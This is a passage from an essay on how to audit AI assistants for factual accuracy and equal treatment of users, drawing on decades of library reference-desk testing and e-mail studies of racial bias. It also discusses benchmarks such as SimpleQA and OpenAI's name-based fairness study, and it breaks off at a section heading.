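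Some objections concerned the fieldwork. The proxies approached whoever looked like the reference librarian, so support staff may have given some of the answers. Generalists and specialists at the same library also received different questions, so the six-point difference between them could come from the questions, unless the researchers rotated the questions from library to library.

### Whether people ask such questions

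Mark Schumacher, who spent twelve to twenty hours a week at a university library's reference desk, reported in *The Crisis in Reference Service* (1987) that questions as esoteric as how much bituminous coal the United States produced in 1868 came up a few times a month at most. Patrons more often wanted to know which periodicals the library held, or asked vaguely for the quickest way to get books on terrorism. He also joked that he was 100 percent accurate on directions to the bathroom. This makes a fair point about averages, because a tester could raise the 55 percent to any figure short of 100 by adding enough questions about the bathroom.

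Whitlatch asked librarians and users at five academic libraries in Northern California to fill in matching questionnaires about every fifth exchange, and both completed them for 257 of 397 exchanges. Only 11.3 percent of the questions were requests for a specific fact, and 18.0 percent were for a particular publication. The other 70.7 percent were requests for material on a subject or for help using the library's sources. Only 17 questions, about 7 percent of those whose purpose she could identify, were both factual and related to coursework or research.

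Whitlatch also questioned whether the test questions were easy. Hernon and McClure had described factual and bibliographic questions as among the easier types, which made 55 percent look like a generous estimate of how reference desks perform across all questions. But the librarians in her study said they were less familiar with the subjects of factual questions than with those of bibliographic ones, and they used the sources for factual questions less often. Library catalogues of that time helped people find books on a subject but were little help in finding a particular number inside a book. Librarians who rarely get factual questions also have little chance to practise answering them.

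Her own evidence on success is weaker because it relies on users' reports of whether they found what they needed. Of those with factual questions, 79 percent said they had. But users can be content with a wrong answer, as Childers's examples show, so this figure doesn't show that the librarians were right 79 percent of the time.

Hernon and McClure replied in a letter that November. They thought it obvious that factual and bibliographic questions don't represent everything people ask at a reference desk, and said that hidden testing examines only specific aspects of the service. They complained that Whitlatch gave no information about the reliability of her own data. They pointed out that researchers using other methods, including Benham and Powell with their open tests, had reached similar results. Their reply is a reasonable defence of a claim about factual questions, but it gives much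 less support to the suggestion that libraries should reconsider the place of reference service, because that suggestion depends on the score representing the service as a whole.

How common factual questions are depends on the library. Childers, in Allen's volume, estimated that they make up about an eighth of the questions at a public library's reference desk. But he also cites two actual counts that found far higher shares, 48 percent of questions asked in person in a 1966 study and 54 percent of telephone questions at a public library in a 1985 study. He thought researchers had favoured factual questions because every proxy can ask them in the same way and a scorer can tell whether the answer is right. This choice made the tests more reliable, meaning that repeated measurements agree, but less valid, meaning that they were less representative of what actually happens at the desk, and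 Childers thought most of the researchers had forgotten this trade-off.

### A middling score by design

Andrew Hubbertz, a later critic, was concerned more with how testers had selected the questions for difficulty than with how typical the questions were. *The Fallacy in the 55 Percent Rule* (Hubbertz, 2007) compares a hidden study to a school exam. A mark of 80 percent means almost nothing by itself, because it is good if the class average is 70 and poor if the average is 90. Someone who sets an exam to rank students leaves out questions that everybody or nobody can answer, because they don't distinguish between students.

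The early library testers openly did the same. Crowley tried out his questions in advance and dropped one that librarians answered more than 75 percent of the time and two that they answered less than 25 percent of the time. Marcia Myers chose questions mostly within those limits for her study of telephone service. Jassim Jirjees started with 83 questions and kept 35 of middling difficulty. Michael Ramsden, who tested public libraries in Melbourne in 1978, tried to avoid questions that were certain to get a right answer, but he included one about the location of Quito that was answered correctly at every library. Hubbertz argues that if a tester keeps only questions of middling difficulty, the average score will be middling too, however good the librarians are.

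He is right about this, though the argument has limits. An average of questions that each score between 25 and 75 percent must also lie between 25 and 75, but that range is wide enough to hold both Crowley's and Childers's averages, which are 18 points apart. Selection explains why these studies never produced an average of 90 percent, but it can't explain that 18-point difference. Hernon and McClure also used a different safeguard from Crowley's, asking librarians and researchers to judge whether their fifteen questions were typical. The errors were also real, since librarians gave wrong answers 96 times when the library's own collection could have settled the question.

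Later studies show how much the score depends on the questions. Agosto and Anderton (2007), in *Whatever Happened to "Always Cite the Source?"*, telephoned the 25 largest public library systems in the United States and Canada. They asked five questions that library students remembered having asked by phone, such as the date of Valentine's Day and the population of Montana. The libraries answered 117 of 125 calls correctly, or 93.6 percent. They did worst on the French word for "chiropractor", which 20 of the 25 got right.

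Agosto and Anderton compare this with two other telephone studies. In one, rural libraries scored 81 percent on questions like "What is a nautical mile?" In the other, Juris Dilevko and Elizabeth Dolan asked 21 Canadian libraries about topics then in the news, including whether it was legal to sell a certain gasoline additive, and the libraries scored 34.2 percent. Question difficulty very probably explains most of the spread from 34 to 94 percent, though perhaps not all of it, because the libraries and the years also differed.

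In an earlier article, which Bivens-Tatum summarises in *Alternatives to Deception*, Hubbertz also complained that many researchers had given different questions to different libraries. A library that happened to get three hard ones would look worse than its neighbour even if its service was just as good. He suspected that this explained much of the inconsistency in the published results. He proposed giving every library the same test, with an adequate sample, and using the results only to compare ways of running a service.

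An audit for equal treatment can withstand Hubbertz's criticism better than the 55 percent rule did, because it compares two groups. The tester's choice of questions partly determines the overall score, but that matters little for detecting a difference if both groups get identical questions. Uniform tests are also far easier to give to an AI assistant than to librarians, who would notice if one stranger after another asked about coal production in 1868.

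### Why the transcripts gave 92 percent

Arnold and Kaske (2005), in *Evaluating the quality of a chat service*, took their questions from chat transcripts instead of inventing them. They read all 351 transcripts from eight months of the University of Maryland's service, found 419 questions and judged 91.72 percent of the answers correct. They thought the difference from the usual 55 percent deserved further research.

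The mix of questions could explain it. About 41 percent were about the library's own policies and procedures, which its staff ought to know. Only 14 percent were ready reference, the librarians' term for short factual questions that one or two sources can settle, and 3 percent were research questions. The accuracy varied widely between types. In round numbers, the librarians got 35 of the 419 questions wrong, and 59 of the 419 were ready reference. If all the errors had been in ready reference, the correct-answer rate for that type would have been:

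(59 − 35) / 59 = 41 percent

If none had been, it would have been 100 percent. So the overall figure of 92 percent is equally consistent with the 55 percent rule and with near-perfect work on factual questions, and the breakdown by type is needed to distinguish them.

In his 2002 article *Reference Is Better Than We Thought*, John Richardson reported that about 90 percent of the time, expert judges approved of the source or search strategy that librarians recommended. This standard is more generous than requiring a correct answer, since a librarian who points to the right book succeeds even if the patron never finds the page. A similar allowance had nearly doubled the Illinois State score. Richardson's result therefore weakens the impression that librarians fail nearly half the time, but it doesn't refute Hernon and McClure's result.

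McClure, one of the inventors of the 55 percent rule, later worked on real questions in the North Carolina transcript study, which he wrote with Pomerantz and one other colleague. They concluded that the quality of reference service was high overall, though the librarians were reviewing their own service and had some reason to be kind. This favourable finding need not conflict with the 55 percent rule.

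### How the choice of questions changes a gap

A made-up example shows how both sides can be right about accuracy, and what follows for a comparison between groups. Suppose that people ask an assistant 100 questions on an ordinary day. Sixty are easy, thirty are middling and ten are hard. Users in group A and group B ask exactly the same questions and get these results:

| Difficulty | Questions in 100 | Group A correct | Group B correct | Service gap |
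|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 95% | 94% | 1 point |
| Middling | 30 | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| Hard | 10 | 5% | 4% | 1 point |
| Everyday mix | 100 | 74% | 70.3% | 3.7 points |

The bottom row is a weighted average, in which each kind of question counts according to how often people ask it:

group A: 0.6 × 95 + 0.3 × 55 + 0.1 × 5 = 74 percent

group B: 0.6 × 94 + 0.3 × 45 + 0.1 × 4 = 70.3 percent

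A tester who followed Crowley's practice would drop the easy and hard questions and report that group A gets correct answers 55 percent of the time. Someone who read the transcripts would report 74 percent. Both measurements would be correct, but only the second shows how often group A gets correct answers on an ordinary day.

The gap depends even more on the choice of questions. On easy questions it is 1 point, which a small audit could easily miss. On medium-difficulty questions it is 10 points, which is large enough to notice, but reporting "10 points worse" would exaggerate the everyday difference almost threefold. To detect a gap, an auditor should use questions hard enough that the assistant sometimes fails. Measuring the everyday gap requires a realistic mix of questions.

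One audit can do both jobs. The auditor sorts real requests by difficulty, tests more of the middling ones than their share would justify, and then restores the true proportions in the calculation:

everyday gap = 0.6 × easy gap + 0.3 × middling gap + 0.1 × hard gap

With the figures above, the everyday gap is 0.6 + 3 + 0.1, or 3.7 points. The auditor still needs to measure the gap on easy questions carefully, because they carry the largest weight. Overestimating that gap by 2 points would make the everyday gap 1.2 points too high.

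The two groups may also ask different mixtures of questions, as different kinds of user did at Maryland. Suppose that out of every 100 questions from group B, 40 are easy, 50 middling and 10 hard. On that mixture, group A would receive correct answers to 66 percent of questions and group B to 60.5 percent, a gap of 5.5 points. This is a better estimate of how much accuracy group B loses to unequal service on the questions its members ask. It would be sensible to publish the gap for both mixtures, but each calculation must use the same mixture for both groups.

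### Where to find real requests

The best source of test questions is the assistant's own conversations, and an auditor who works with the company that runs it can ask for a random sample with the personal details removed. A public library or city office that is about to put an assistant on its website can use its old chats and e-mails, which are nearly as good. For testing general knowledge, the older library studies are still useful models, since Hall printed the complete list of test questions from Brigham Young in an appendix.

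Outsiders usually have to rely on public collections. For *WildChat* (2024), Wenting Zhao and colleagues offered people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record their conversations, and released about a million of them. These are real requests in people's own words, with the misspellings and missing context that test-writers tend to fix. But the people who found the offer on a site for software developers are hardly typical of the public. Agosto and Anderton's method, asking people what they once wanted to know, can reach any group the auditor chooses. But it gave them only eight questions, and people probably remember their odder requests best.

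Wherever the questions come from, the auditor should count the types of request before choosing any. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues classified a large sample of messages. About a quarter sought information, about a quarter asked for help with writing, and somewhat more asked for practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice. An audit that used only factual questions would leave out most of what people do with ChatGPT, so Whitlatch's complaint would apply to it too. The proportions will be quite different for a shop's assistant or a tax helper. An auditor who can score only factual answers should title the results "accuracy of factual answers" instead of "quality of the assistant".

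### How well assistants answer library-type questions

SimpleQA, the best-known test of short factual questions for AI models, repeats the history of the 55 percent rule rather closely. Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI described it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). It contains 4,326 questions, each with a single, settled answer. The question writers saw how four OpenAI models answered each question and could keep it only if at least one answer was wrong. This rule applies only the top half of Crowley's filter. GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, answered 38 percent of the questions correctly.

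The writers had thrown out the questions that all four models could answer, which would include the ones about Valentine's Day and very likely Quito. ChatGPT's score therefore doesn't mean that it got most factual questions wrong. The test separates one model from another, which is what Hubbertz thought such tests were good for. Google reported in November 2025 that its Gemini 3 Pro scored 72 percent on a cleaned-up version with 1,000 questions, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 35 percent.

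Those scores are for models working from memory. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-4o with web search scored 90 percent on SimpleQA, compared with 38 percent without it. Adding search made more difference than most changes of model do, which is a good reason to audit the finished product and record whether search was on. Models have improved a great deal since, so a current assistant with search will probably do better still.

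Questions about the news are harder for AI assistants, as they were for Crowley's librarians. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, for which journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers from four assistants to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. The remaining 55 percent matches the disputed figure only by coincidence. Many of the problems were missing or misleading sources, and 20 percent of the answers had major accuracy problems. The assistants have since changed, but however good the model is, the right answer to a news question may be only a few hours old.

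An auditor who borrows a list of questions from a library study will therefore find that most of them no longer reveal differences in how well users are served. Better questions ask about recent events or local services with outdated web pages, or leave out something the assistant ought to ask about. A short pilot will show which of these the audited assistant sometimes gets wrong.

The pilot must include every identity. The assistant might correctly answer the shopper who asks whether a pot lid can go in the dishwasher 99 times in 100 when the question is in standard English, but only 60 times in 100 when it is in another dialect. An auditor who piloted the question only in standard English would drop it as too easy. The worked example assumed that the two groups fare almost equally on easy questions, and that assumption fails if the assistant doesn't understand how somebody writes. If the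 gap were 10 points on the easy questions as well, the everyday gap would be 9.1 points instead of 3.7.

Keeping only the questions on which group B did worst in the pilot will make the assistant look more unfair than it is, because some of those results will be chance. It is safer to choose questions by difficulty, keeping any on which the assistant sometimes fails either group, and to collect new answers for the real test rather than count the pilot's.

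### Fixing the correct answers

Even a simple question can have a debatable answer. Childers gives the example of the post office abbreviation for Alaska. The tester has to decide in advance, somewhat arbitrarily, whether the librarian must specify two capital letters with no space or full stop, or whether "a, k" is enough. When Agosto and Anderton asked for the population of Montana, one librarian offered both the 2000 census figure and a 2003 estimate. Whitlatch, citing the librarianship scholar Patrick Wilson, raises the more general problem that reference books conflict with one another, contain errors and go out of date.

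For each question, the answer key should record the answer, its source, the date someone checked it, the variants that count as correct, and when the answer may go out of date. The name of a state's governor, for example, needs checking on the morning of the test. Two people should look up each answer separately, and if they still disagree after discussing it, the question is probably unsuitable. The key should also stay off the internet, where the assistant's search tool could find it.

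Errors in the answer key matter more as assistants improve. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3 percent of the answers in SimpleQA were wrong or otherwise faulty. Suppose an assistant is right 97 percent of the time and the key is wrong for 3 percent of the questions. The scorer will mark about 6 percent of the assistant's answers as errors, and about half of those answers will be correct. The same faults would hardly have changed a librarian's score of 55 percent. In a matched test, a faulty key usually lowers both groups' scores equally, so it distorts overall accuracy much more than the gap between the groups.

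That holds only if the correct answer is the same for both test users. A citizen and a recent immigrant who ask whether they can vote in November should often get different answers, and a scorer who used one answer key for both would record a service gap even when the assistant answered both correctly. Such questions need a separate answer key for each identity, or should be left out.

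## Varying who asks: what hidden tests of equal treatment in libraries found

Once an auditor has chosen the questions and checked the answers, they can keep both the same and change who asks. Library researchers have mostly done this by changing the name on an e-mail. Some found that librarians served Black or Arab patrons worse. Others found no difference, including in one study that used much of the same data as a study that did.

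### One student at twenty desks

*If I ask, will they answer?* (Curry, 2005) examined how librarians treat gay and lesbian teenagers. Curry sent a 19-year-old student, posing as a 15-year-old called Angela, to 20 public library branches in and around Vancouver. Angela asked for books on starting a gay-straight alliance, a school club for gay students and their supporters. If the librarian asked enough questions, she also asked for novels the club could read. The heads of all 11 library systems knew about the study and chose not to tell their desk staff.

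Stevens (2018), in *Curry’s Study on the Quality of Public Library Reference Service*, reports that half the librarians responded warmly, most of the others neutrally, and three with disapproval. Angela recorded frowns, lip-biting, an apparent hurry to get rid of her, and a reference to gay and lesbian novels as "weird fiction". Lack of skill was more common than hostility. Three-quarters of the librarians searched the catalogue only under the word "gay", and just three showed her how to use the library's online resources. She said she would go back to eight of the 20 libraries.

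Angela did not ask a comparison question, so the study cannot show a service gap. The same librarians might have searched just as badly for a girl who wanted to start a chess club. The frowns are better evidence of prejudice, because few librarians would frown at a question about chess. But the reports of frowning come from the notes of one student, who knew what the study was about.

A matched version could vary either the subject or the person asking. Angela could ask about both clubs to test whether the subject changes the service. To test whether the person asking matters, Angela and a middle-aged teacher could both ask about the gay-straight alliance. An AI assistant could pass one of these tests and fail the other.

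### Six names and 23 libraries

Shachaf and Horowitz (2006), in *Are virtual reference services color blind?*, varied only the person asking. Of the 123 large North American research libraries they invited, 23 (19 percent) agreed to take part. In autumn 2005 they e-mailed each library's reference service once a week for six weeks, each time under a different name. They asked about an old dissertation, the origin of a sports team's name, the city's population in two different years, or a topic in the library's special collections, or requested a copy of an article on Jane Austen's *Emma*. They expected most libraries to answer anyone's questions about the institution and its city, but to refuse outsiders the article and help with the topic.

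They concluded that librarians gave African Americans and Arabs worse service than the other groups. Their conference paper on the same 138 e-mails, *Beneath the Wires* (2006), gives the figures in the third and fourth columns below. The last column comes from a larger study two years later.

| Name | Intended group | Replies that answered the question | Average wait, 2006 | Average wait, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
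| Mary Anderson | White Christian | 10 of 26 | 1.5 days | 1.3 days |
| Moshe Cohen | Jewish | 8 of 25 | 0.4 days | 1.0 days |
| Ahmed Ibrahim | Arab Muslim | 5 of 32 | 3.6 days | 0.6 days |
| Latoya Johnson | African American | 6 of 31 | 3.4 days | 1.2 days |
| Rosa Manuz | Hispanic | 10 of 29 | 1.0 days | 0.4 days |
| Chang Su | Chinese | 6 of 27 | 0.6 days | 0.8 days |

The conference paper reports six statistical tests, and only the one on waiting time found a significant difference between the names, although the 2006 figures look worse for Ahmed and Latoya. If names made no difference, six independent tests at the .05 level would still produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time.

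The waiting times are also a problem. Each week, Shachaf and Horowitz sent all 23 e-mails under one invented name, going through the names in alphabetical order of surname. All of Ahmed's questions therefore arrived in the third week, so a busy week at the libraries would have slowed only the replies to him. Because Mary's and Latoya's questions went out at weekends, the researchers thought it fair to compare those two only with each other. Latoya waited longer than Mary, but the difference was not significant, and neither was the difference between Ahmed and Mary. So the finding that librarians kept Black and Arab patrons waiting longer than white ones depends on Moshe, whom the researchers counted as white.

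A few very late replies also had a large effect on the average. Some replies to Ahmed came on the 31st day, and a single 31-day delay among 32 messages adds almost a day to the average. Furlan (2007), in *Virtual Racism Rears its Head*, criticised the journal article for charting averages that such outliers could skew. She also noted that it didn't say whether the people coding the replies could see which name each reply was for, and that nobody had checked what the names suggested to readers. The researchers discussed many of the study's limitations, but she found that their closing statements left them out.

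### A larger study finds no gap

In *Service Equality in Virtual Reference*, Shachaf, Oltmann and Horowitz (2008) described the 2006 study as a pilot and set out to correct its faults. They analysed 676 e-mails, 324 to university libraries and 352 to public ones, and found no significant difference between patron groups in speed, reliability or courtesy.

The university half combines 138 e-mails sent to 23 libraries in the autumn of 2005, almost certainly the ones from the pilot, with 186 sent to 31 more libraries the following spring, so it is not a fresh test. The spring design was better because each week the researchers sent the same question to all 31 libraries and divided the libraries among the six names, so a busy week would have affected e-mails under every name.

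In the combined data, Ahmed went from the longest wait to the second shortest. The new e-mails may explain part of this, but the two papers also seem to have measured time differently. The 2006 paper averaged the times for every message received, often more than one per question, while the 2008 paper used one time per question. A library that answered Ahmed the same day and wrote again a month later would look slow by the first method and fast by the second.

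For the public libraries, the researchers used two Black names, Latoya Jones and Tyrone Jackson, and two white names, Emily Baker and Todd Kelly. Each pair had one woman and one man. In the 2006 study, gender could have affected the comparisons because Ahmed and Moshe were men while Latoya, Mary and Rosa were women. Each of the 88 public libraries received four easy questions, such as the average temperature in London in May. Librarians left unanswered 23 questions each from Latoya, Tyrone and Emily, and 25 from Todd.

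Librarians replied to 74 percent of the e-mails with Black names and 73 percent of those with white names. These rates are nearly equal, but the study sent so few e-mails that, allowing for chance, the true reply rate for Black names could be anywhere from about 8 points lower to about 10 points higher than the rate for white names. Shachaf and colleagues list "equality of service" as a statistically significant finding, which is a mistake, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. Elsewhere they are more careful, and allow that their result may be an outlier caused by the study's limitations.

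The researchers also found a significant difference that they discount. University librarians used Chang Su's first name in 9 of 54 cases, compared with 20 to 26 for the other five people, and wrote out the full name more often. The researchers suggest that librarians could not tell which part was the surname, since Chinese names traditionally put it first. That is probably right, but Chang Su still received slightly different service.

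Ahmed did better than Mary on one request. Librarians were supposed to refuse outsiders the article on *Emma* because of licensing rules, but they sent it to Ahmed four times and never to Mary. The numbers are far too small to show favouritism. Still, requests where staff can either follow a rule or make an exception are a good place to look for unequal treatment.

### Nineteen thousand public offices

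*Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services* (Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos, 2017) reports the largest test. The three economists e-mailed 19,079 local public offices in the United States in the spring of 2015. Of these, 4,894 were libraries, and the others included school districts and sheriffs. Each office received a short question signed by Jake Mueller, Greg Walsh, DeShawn Jackson or Tyrone Washington. In the e-mails to libraries, the sender said he wanted to join and asked either about opening hours or about what he needed to do.

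Overall, the offices answered 71.7 percent of the e-mails with white names and 68.0 percent of those with Black names. Libraries answered 69.1 and 65.0 percent, a gap of 4.1 points. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about twice in a thousand such experiments. Sheriffs had the largest gap, 7 points.

When librarians did reply, their replies to the Black names were also less likely to be cordial, by nearly 5 percentage points. The measure was crude, since a computer looked for the sender's name or for words such as "Dear", "Hello" and "Thank". Across all the offices, replies to Black and white names were about equally long and equally fast.

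The researchers did not check whether the answers were correct, so their result does not contradict Shachaf and colleagues' finding that accuracy was equal. But the two studies do differ on how often librarians replied, since the earlier one found no gap in reply rates.

### Hamer's English test and a large American one

Sally Hamer used the 2006 design in England for *Colour blind* (2021). Without asking permission, she e-mailed 24 university libraries as six fictional women whose names were chosen to represent the country's main ethnic groups. Librarians replied to 133 of her 144 e-mails. Goldstein (2022) reports in *Uneven Adherence to Professional Guidelines and Potential Ethnic Bias in Service Provision* that Hamer concluded that Ebunoluwa Nweke, the Black African patron, received the worst service overall and Zhao Jinghua, the Chinese patron, the best.

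Goldstein considered the claim of bias premature. Hamer had coded the replies for 27 features, such as greetings and referrals, and the counts for the six women were similar but not identical. Goldstein saw no consistent pattern that would distinguish prejudice from ordinary variation between librarians. Hamer acknowledged that the sample was small, but treated this as a reason not to generalise to other libraries. Goldstein objected that 158 replies divided among the six women were too few to detect a difference even within the sample.

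The number of features makes this worse. Six names form 15 pairs, so comparing every pair on 27 features takes 405 comparisons. If librarians treated everybody the same, around 20 of those would still look significant at the .05 level.

One of Hamer's findings is more credible because it resembles the one about Chang Su. In *Racial Bias in Reader Services*, a summary of a talk by Hamer, Katherine Knight reports that librarians addressed Zhao Jinghua incorrectly more often than correctly. In 11 percent of replies they called her only "Zhao", her family name, though they addressed nobody else by family name alone. A quick web search would have shown which name was which. She got an answer to every e-mail and, by Hamer's measures, the best service of the six, so an overall score would have hidden how often librarians got her name wrong.

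For *Gender and racial bias in email reference services*, Vladoiu, Fichman and Liu (2023) ran a much larger test, sending 1,960 e-mails to 505 American university and public libraries. They varied race and gender separately, and rotated the names and questions as the 2008 study had. They found equitable service overall, with some exceptions that favoured the white woman in both kinds of library and others that favoured the Black man in university libraries. The exceptions favouring the Black man may be due to chance or to a particular effort by librarians, and nothing in the study favours either explanation, but prejudice against Black patrons would not produce them.

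### How small a gap each study could detect

Differences in the studies' sizes explain much of the conflict. Suppose librarians everywhere answer 69 percent of e-mails with white names and 65 percent of those with Black names, as in the 2015 experiment. The table shows how often a study of each size would find a statistically significant gap in replies between two groups.

| Study | E-mails per group | Chance of detecting the gap |
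|---|---|---|
| Shachaf and Horowitz | 23 | 6% |
| Hamer | 24 | 6% |
| Shachaf and colleagues, university libraries | 54 | 7% |
| Shachaf and colleagues, public libraries | 176 | 13% |
| Vladoiu and colleagues | about 980 | 49% |
| Giulietti and colleagues, libraries only | about 2,450 | 87% |

These figures treat every e-mail as independent, which slightly understates the chance of finding a gap in studies that wrote to the same library under several names. Still, the two smallest studies had a chance of finding the gap barely above the 5 percent rate of false alarms, and even 1,960 e-mails give only about a 50 percent chance. The "no difference" results of 2008 and 2023 are therefore compatible with the 4-point gap of 2015, and counting studies for and against discrimination would be misleading.

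Small studies also exaggerate the gaps they do find. With 23 e-mails per name, a difference in reply rates must reach about 27 points to count as significant, so any significant gap is likely to be much larger than the true one.

### Missing replies and worse replies

A patron who never hears back has received no service, but many measures of quality leave that patron out. Shachaf and colleagues explain that they entered 200 hours as the waiting time for a question without a reply. For the public libraries this can't be right. Latoya Jones sent 88 questions and 23 went unanswered, which would by themselves bring her average to:

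(23 × 200) / 88 = 52 hours

The paper gives her average as 19 hours, which evidently excludes questions that got no reply. This had little effect on the comparison because the four people had almost the same number of unanswered questions. In a study where librarians ignored one group more often, an average like this would hide the worst service that group received.

It is safer to count from the number of requests sent. In the 2015 experiment, about 74 percent of the library replies to white names and 70 percent of those to Black names were cordial, once the adjusted gap is applied to the overall average. Per 100 e-mails sent, that gives:

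white names: 69.1 × 0.74 = 51 cordial replies

Black names: 65.0 × 0.70 = 45 cordial replies

The gap is about 6 points, larger than the gap in replies or in cordiality alone. An AI assistant nearly always replies, so the equivalent of a library not replying is a refusal or an answer that changes the subject.

### What a name tells a librarian

Besides race, a librarian may guess a sender's class, age, religion or country of birth from a name, and may guess wrongly. The four names in the 2008 public library study came from the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's well-known experiment on job applications. They had taken distinctively Black and white first names from Massachusetts birth certificates of the 1970s and run a pilot study to check how people perceived them. The six names in the university study came from online lists of common baby names, without any such check.

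Surnames matter too. Giulietti and colleagues found that e-mails signed Tyrone Washington received replies 66.9 percent of the time and those signed DeShawn Jackson 69.1 percent, a significant difference even though both names were meant to seem Black. The two white names did equally well. In the 2000 census, 90 percent of Americans called Washington were Black, compared with 53 percent of those called Jackson. This suggests that people are treated worse the more clearly their names signal that they are Black, though two names are too few to establish a rule.

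Class is a harder problem. Librarians may ignore DeShawn Jackson because they assume that he is poor and that poor people's questions lead to more work, not simply because of his race. To test this, the researchers wrote to the offices again six weeks later and added "Real Estate Agent" to every signature, a job that pays somewhat more than the American average. If assumptions about poverty had caused the gap, a middle-class job should have narrowed it, but the gap across all the offices stayed almost the same, going from 3.8 points to 3.7.

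That is evidence against the class explanation, but it isn't conclusive. Some officials may not have read the signature, and others may have taken the message for an advertisement, since it also contained the words "Buy - Sell - Rent". The overall reply rate fell from 70 to 63 percent. The researchers acknowledge that an unchanged gap doesn't rule out the class explanation. They also found that the gap was smaller in places where more of the workforce was Black, which fits prejudice among white officials better than a general reluctance to help the poor, although those places also differ from others in many ways.

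It makes little difference to patrons whether librarians ignore them because of their race or because they seem poor. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, because one aimed at race might miss people whom librarians ignore for seeming poor. The researchers suggested an online form that hides the sender's name from staff, which would work in either case.

### Who agreed to take part

Shachaf and colleagues had to ask the libraries for permission first because their institution's human subjects committee required it. They asked the heads of reference departments at the university libraries and the directors of the public ones. Only 16 percent of the university libraries and 23 percent of the public ones agreed, so the sample was self-selected. The researchers recognised that these might be the libraries that cared most about equal service or were most confident that they provided it.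 Librarians who had heard about the study from their managers may also have been more careful.

A simple example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a fifth of libraries volunteer and treat everyone alike, while the other four-fifths have a gap of 5 points. A study of volunteers would find no gap, and a study of all libraries would find:

0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4 points

The economists in 2015 used every working e-mail address they could get. Their sample was imperfect, covering about a third of the country's libraries, but no library was in it because its staff were sure they treated people fairly. Volunteer bias would produce a difference like the one between their result and the 2008 result. It would not explain why the 2006 pilot found worse service, because the pilot also relied on volunteers. The pilot's timing and size explain that better.

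### Whether libraries improved

The equitable service that Vladoiu and colleagues found could also reflect a real improvement by librarians since 2015. The American Library Association revised its Code of Ethics after the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020. But the Vladoiu study differed from the 2015 one in its names, questions and size, so nobody can tell whether service improved. Improvement is an even less likely explanation for the change between 2006 and 2008, because the two sets of e-mails were only months apart and partly the same.

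### What an audit of an AI assistant should copy

Library researchers rotated names and questions so that no librarian would get the same question from six strangers. An AI auditor rarely needs this rotation and can send every request under every identity in separate conversations. The order should be random, with the identities mixed within each hour. Giving each name its own week, a mistake made in 2006, would be worse here because a company might replace the model during the audit and make one group's service look better than another's.

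An auditor can also show whether a particular assistant is unfair by sending it five thousand messages. The library studies could not do this for a particular library because no library received more than a few e-mails. Even the 2015 experiment could show a gap only across thousands of libraries. The results for one assistant don't apply to its competitors, so each needs its own test.

The 2008 and 2023 studies paired race with gender, which is worth copying, and class should be a third factor from the start. The economists added the job title to everyone's signature in a later round, which made it harder to tell what effect the title had. The auditor would send each request from test users with every combination of race (Black or white), gender (male or female) and class (richer or poorer). Each group also needs several names, with results reported for each name, so that an effect peculiar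 to "Tyrone Washington" isn't mistaken for an effect on the whole group. The auditor should check what the names suggest to people and, separately, what they suggest to a language model, since a model may interpret a name differently from a librarian.

Before sending any requests, the auditor should choose one main measure, such as the share of all requests that get a correct and usable answer, and treat the other measures as leads to follow up. Twenty-seven features are useful for describing service but are a poor basis for claiming discrimination. Forms of address should still be scored separately, because the trouble with Chinese names would not show up in an average. Scorers who judge the answers should not know who asked, so greetings such as "Dear Ahmed" should be removed before they see the replies and scored by someone else.

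Auditors who find no gap should state how large a gap they could have missed. A city choosing an assistant for its website could use a result like "no difference in correct answers, give or take 2 points," but "no significant difference" might only mean that the auditor sent too few messages (24, say) to detect a gap.

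## Creating matched test users for an AI assistant

Most library researchers who compared groups sent the same e-mail under different names, because an e-mail reveals little else about its sender. An auditor can give test users names too, but an AI assistant may also receive a description of the user, a record of past conversations or a request in the user's dialect. Two cues can indicate the same group and still produce different results, so an auditor who uses only one may misjudge how the assistant treats that group.

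### Names and stored memory

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) used names to test whether ChatGPT, made by their employer, OpenAI, was fair to its users. They studied fairness to the person using ChatGPT rather than to someone it helps to judge, such as a job applicant. ChatGPT could get a user's name from Memory, a feature that keeps notes from earlier conversations, or from Custom Instructions, a profile that users write themselves. At the time, it had access to a name in about 15 percent of chats.

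The researchers collected 1.1 million opening messages in English from paying users and sorted them into 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code. They then had the model answer the same message under different first names, chosen to suggest a gender or one of four races. They left out the rest of each conversation because a different first reply would have led the user to write something else.

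GPT-4o graded GPT-4o mini's replies on accuracy, clarity and seven other qualities. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in quality by gender or race.

They also looked for stereotypes. One user had asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or a branch of engineering. Giving a woman the education projects and a man the engineering ones would fit a stereotype, but it could also happen by chance. The researchers therefore subtracted the pairs of replies that went the other way:

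net stereotype rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

If ChatGPT chose each meaning half the time regardless of the name, a quarter of the pairs would fit the stereotype and a quarter would reverse it, so the net rate would be zero. On a random sample of chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1 percent for every model. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2 percent when it wrote stories, while the other models averaged below 1 percent on every task.

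This is good evidence that a name alone had little effect on ChatGPT's answers in 2024, though OpenAI was testing its own product with messages that outsiders can't see. The evidence on racial stereotypes is weaker, because GPT-4o's ratings agreed less well with human ratings. *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (Wang, Clark and Peña, 2026) also found no compelling evidence that three small open models answered library questions differently when the name suggested a different race or ethnicity.

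OpenAI's published wording for Custom Instructions may be one reason for the small effect. It tells the model that the user's profile is irrelevant to 99 percent of requests and should not be acknowledged unless the request is directly related. Names stored in Memory produced roughly twice the rate of stereotypes that names in a profile did, so an auditor should put the name wherever the product normally keeps it. Before starting, the auditor should also use a spare account to ask the assistant for the user's name. If the assistant can't give it, the two test users may be sending identical requests, and finding no gap between them would not be evidence of equal service.

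### A stated biography

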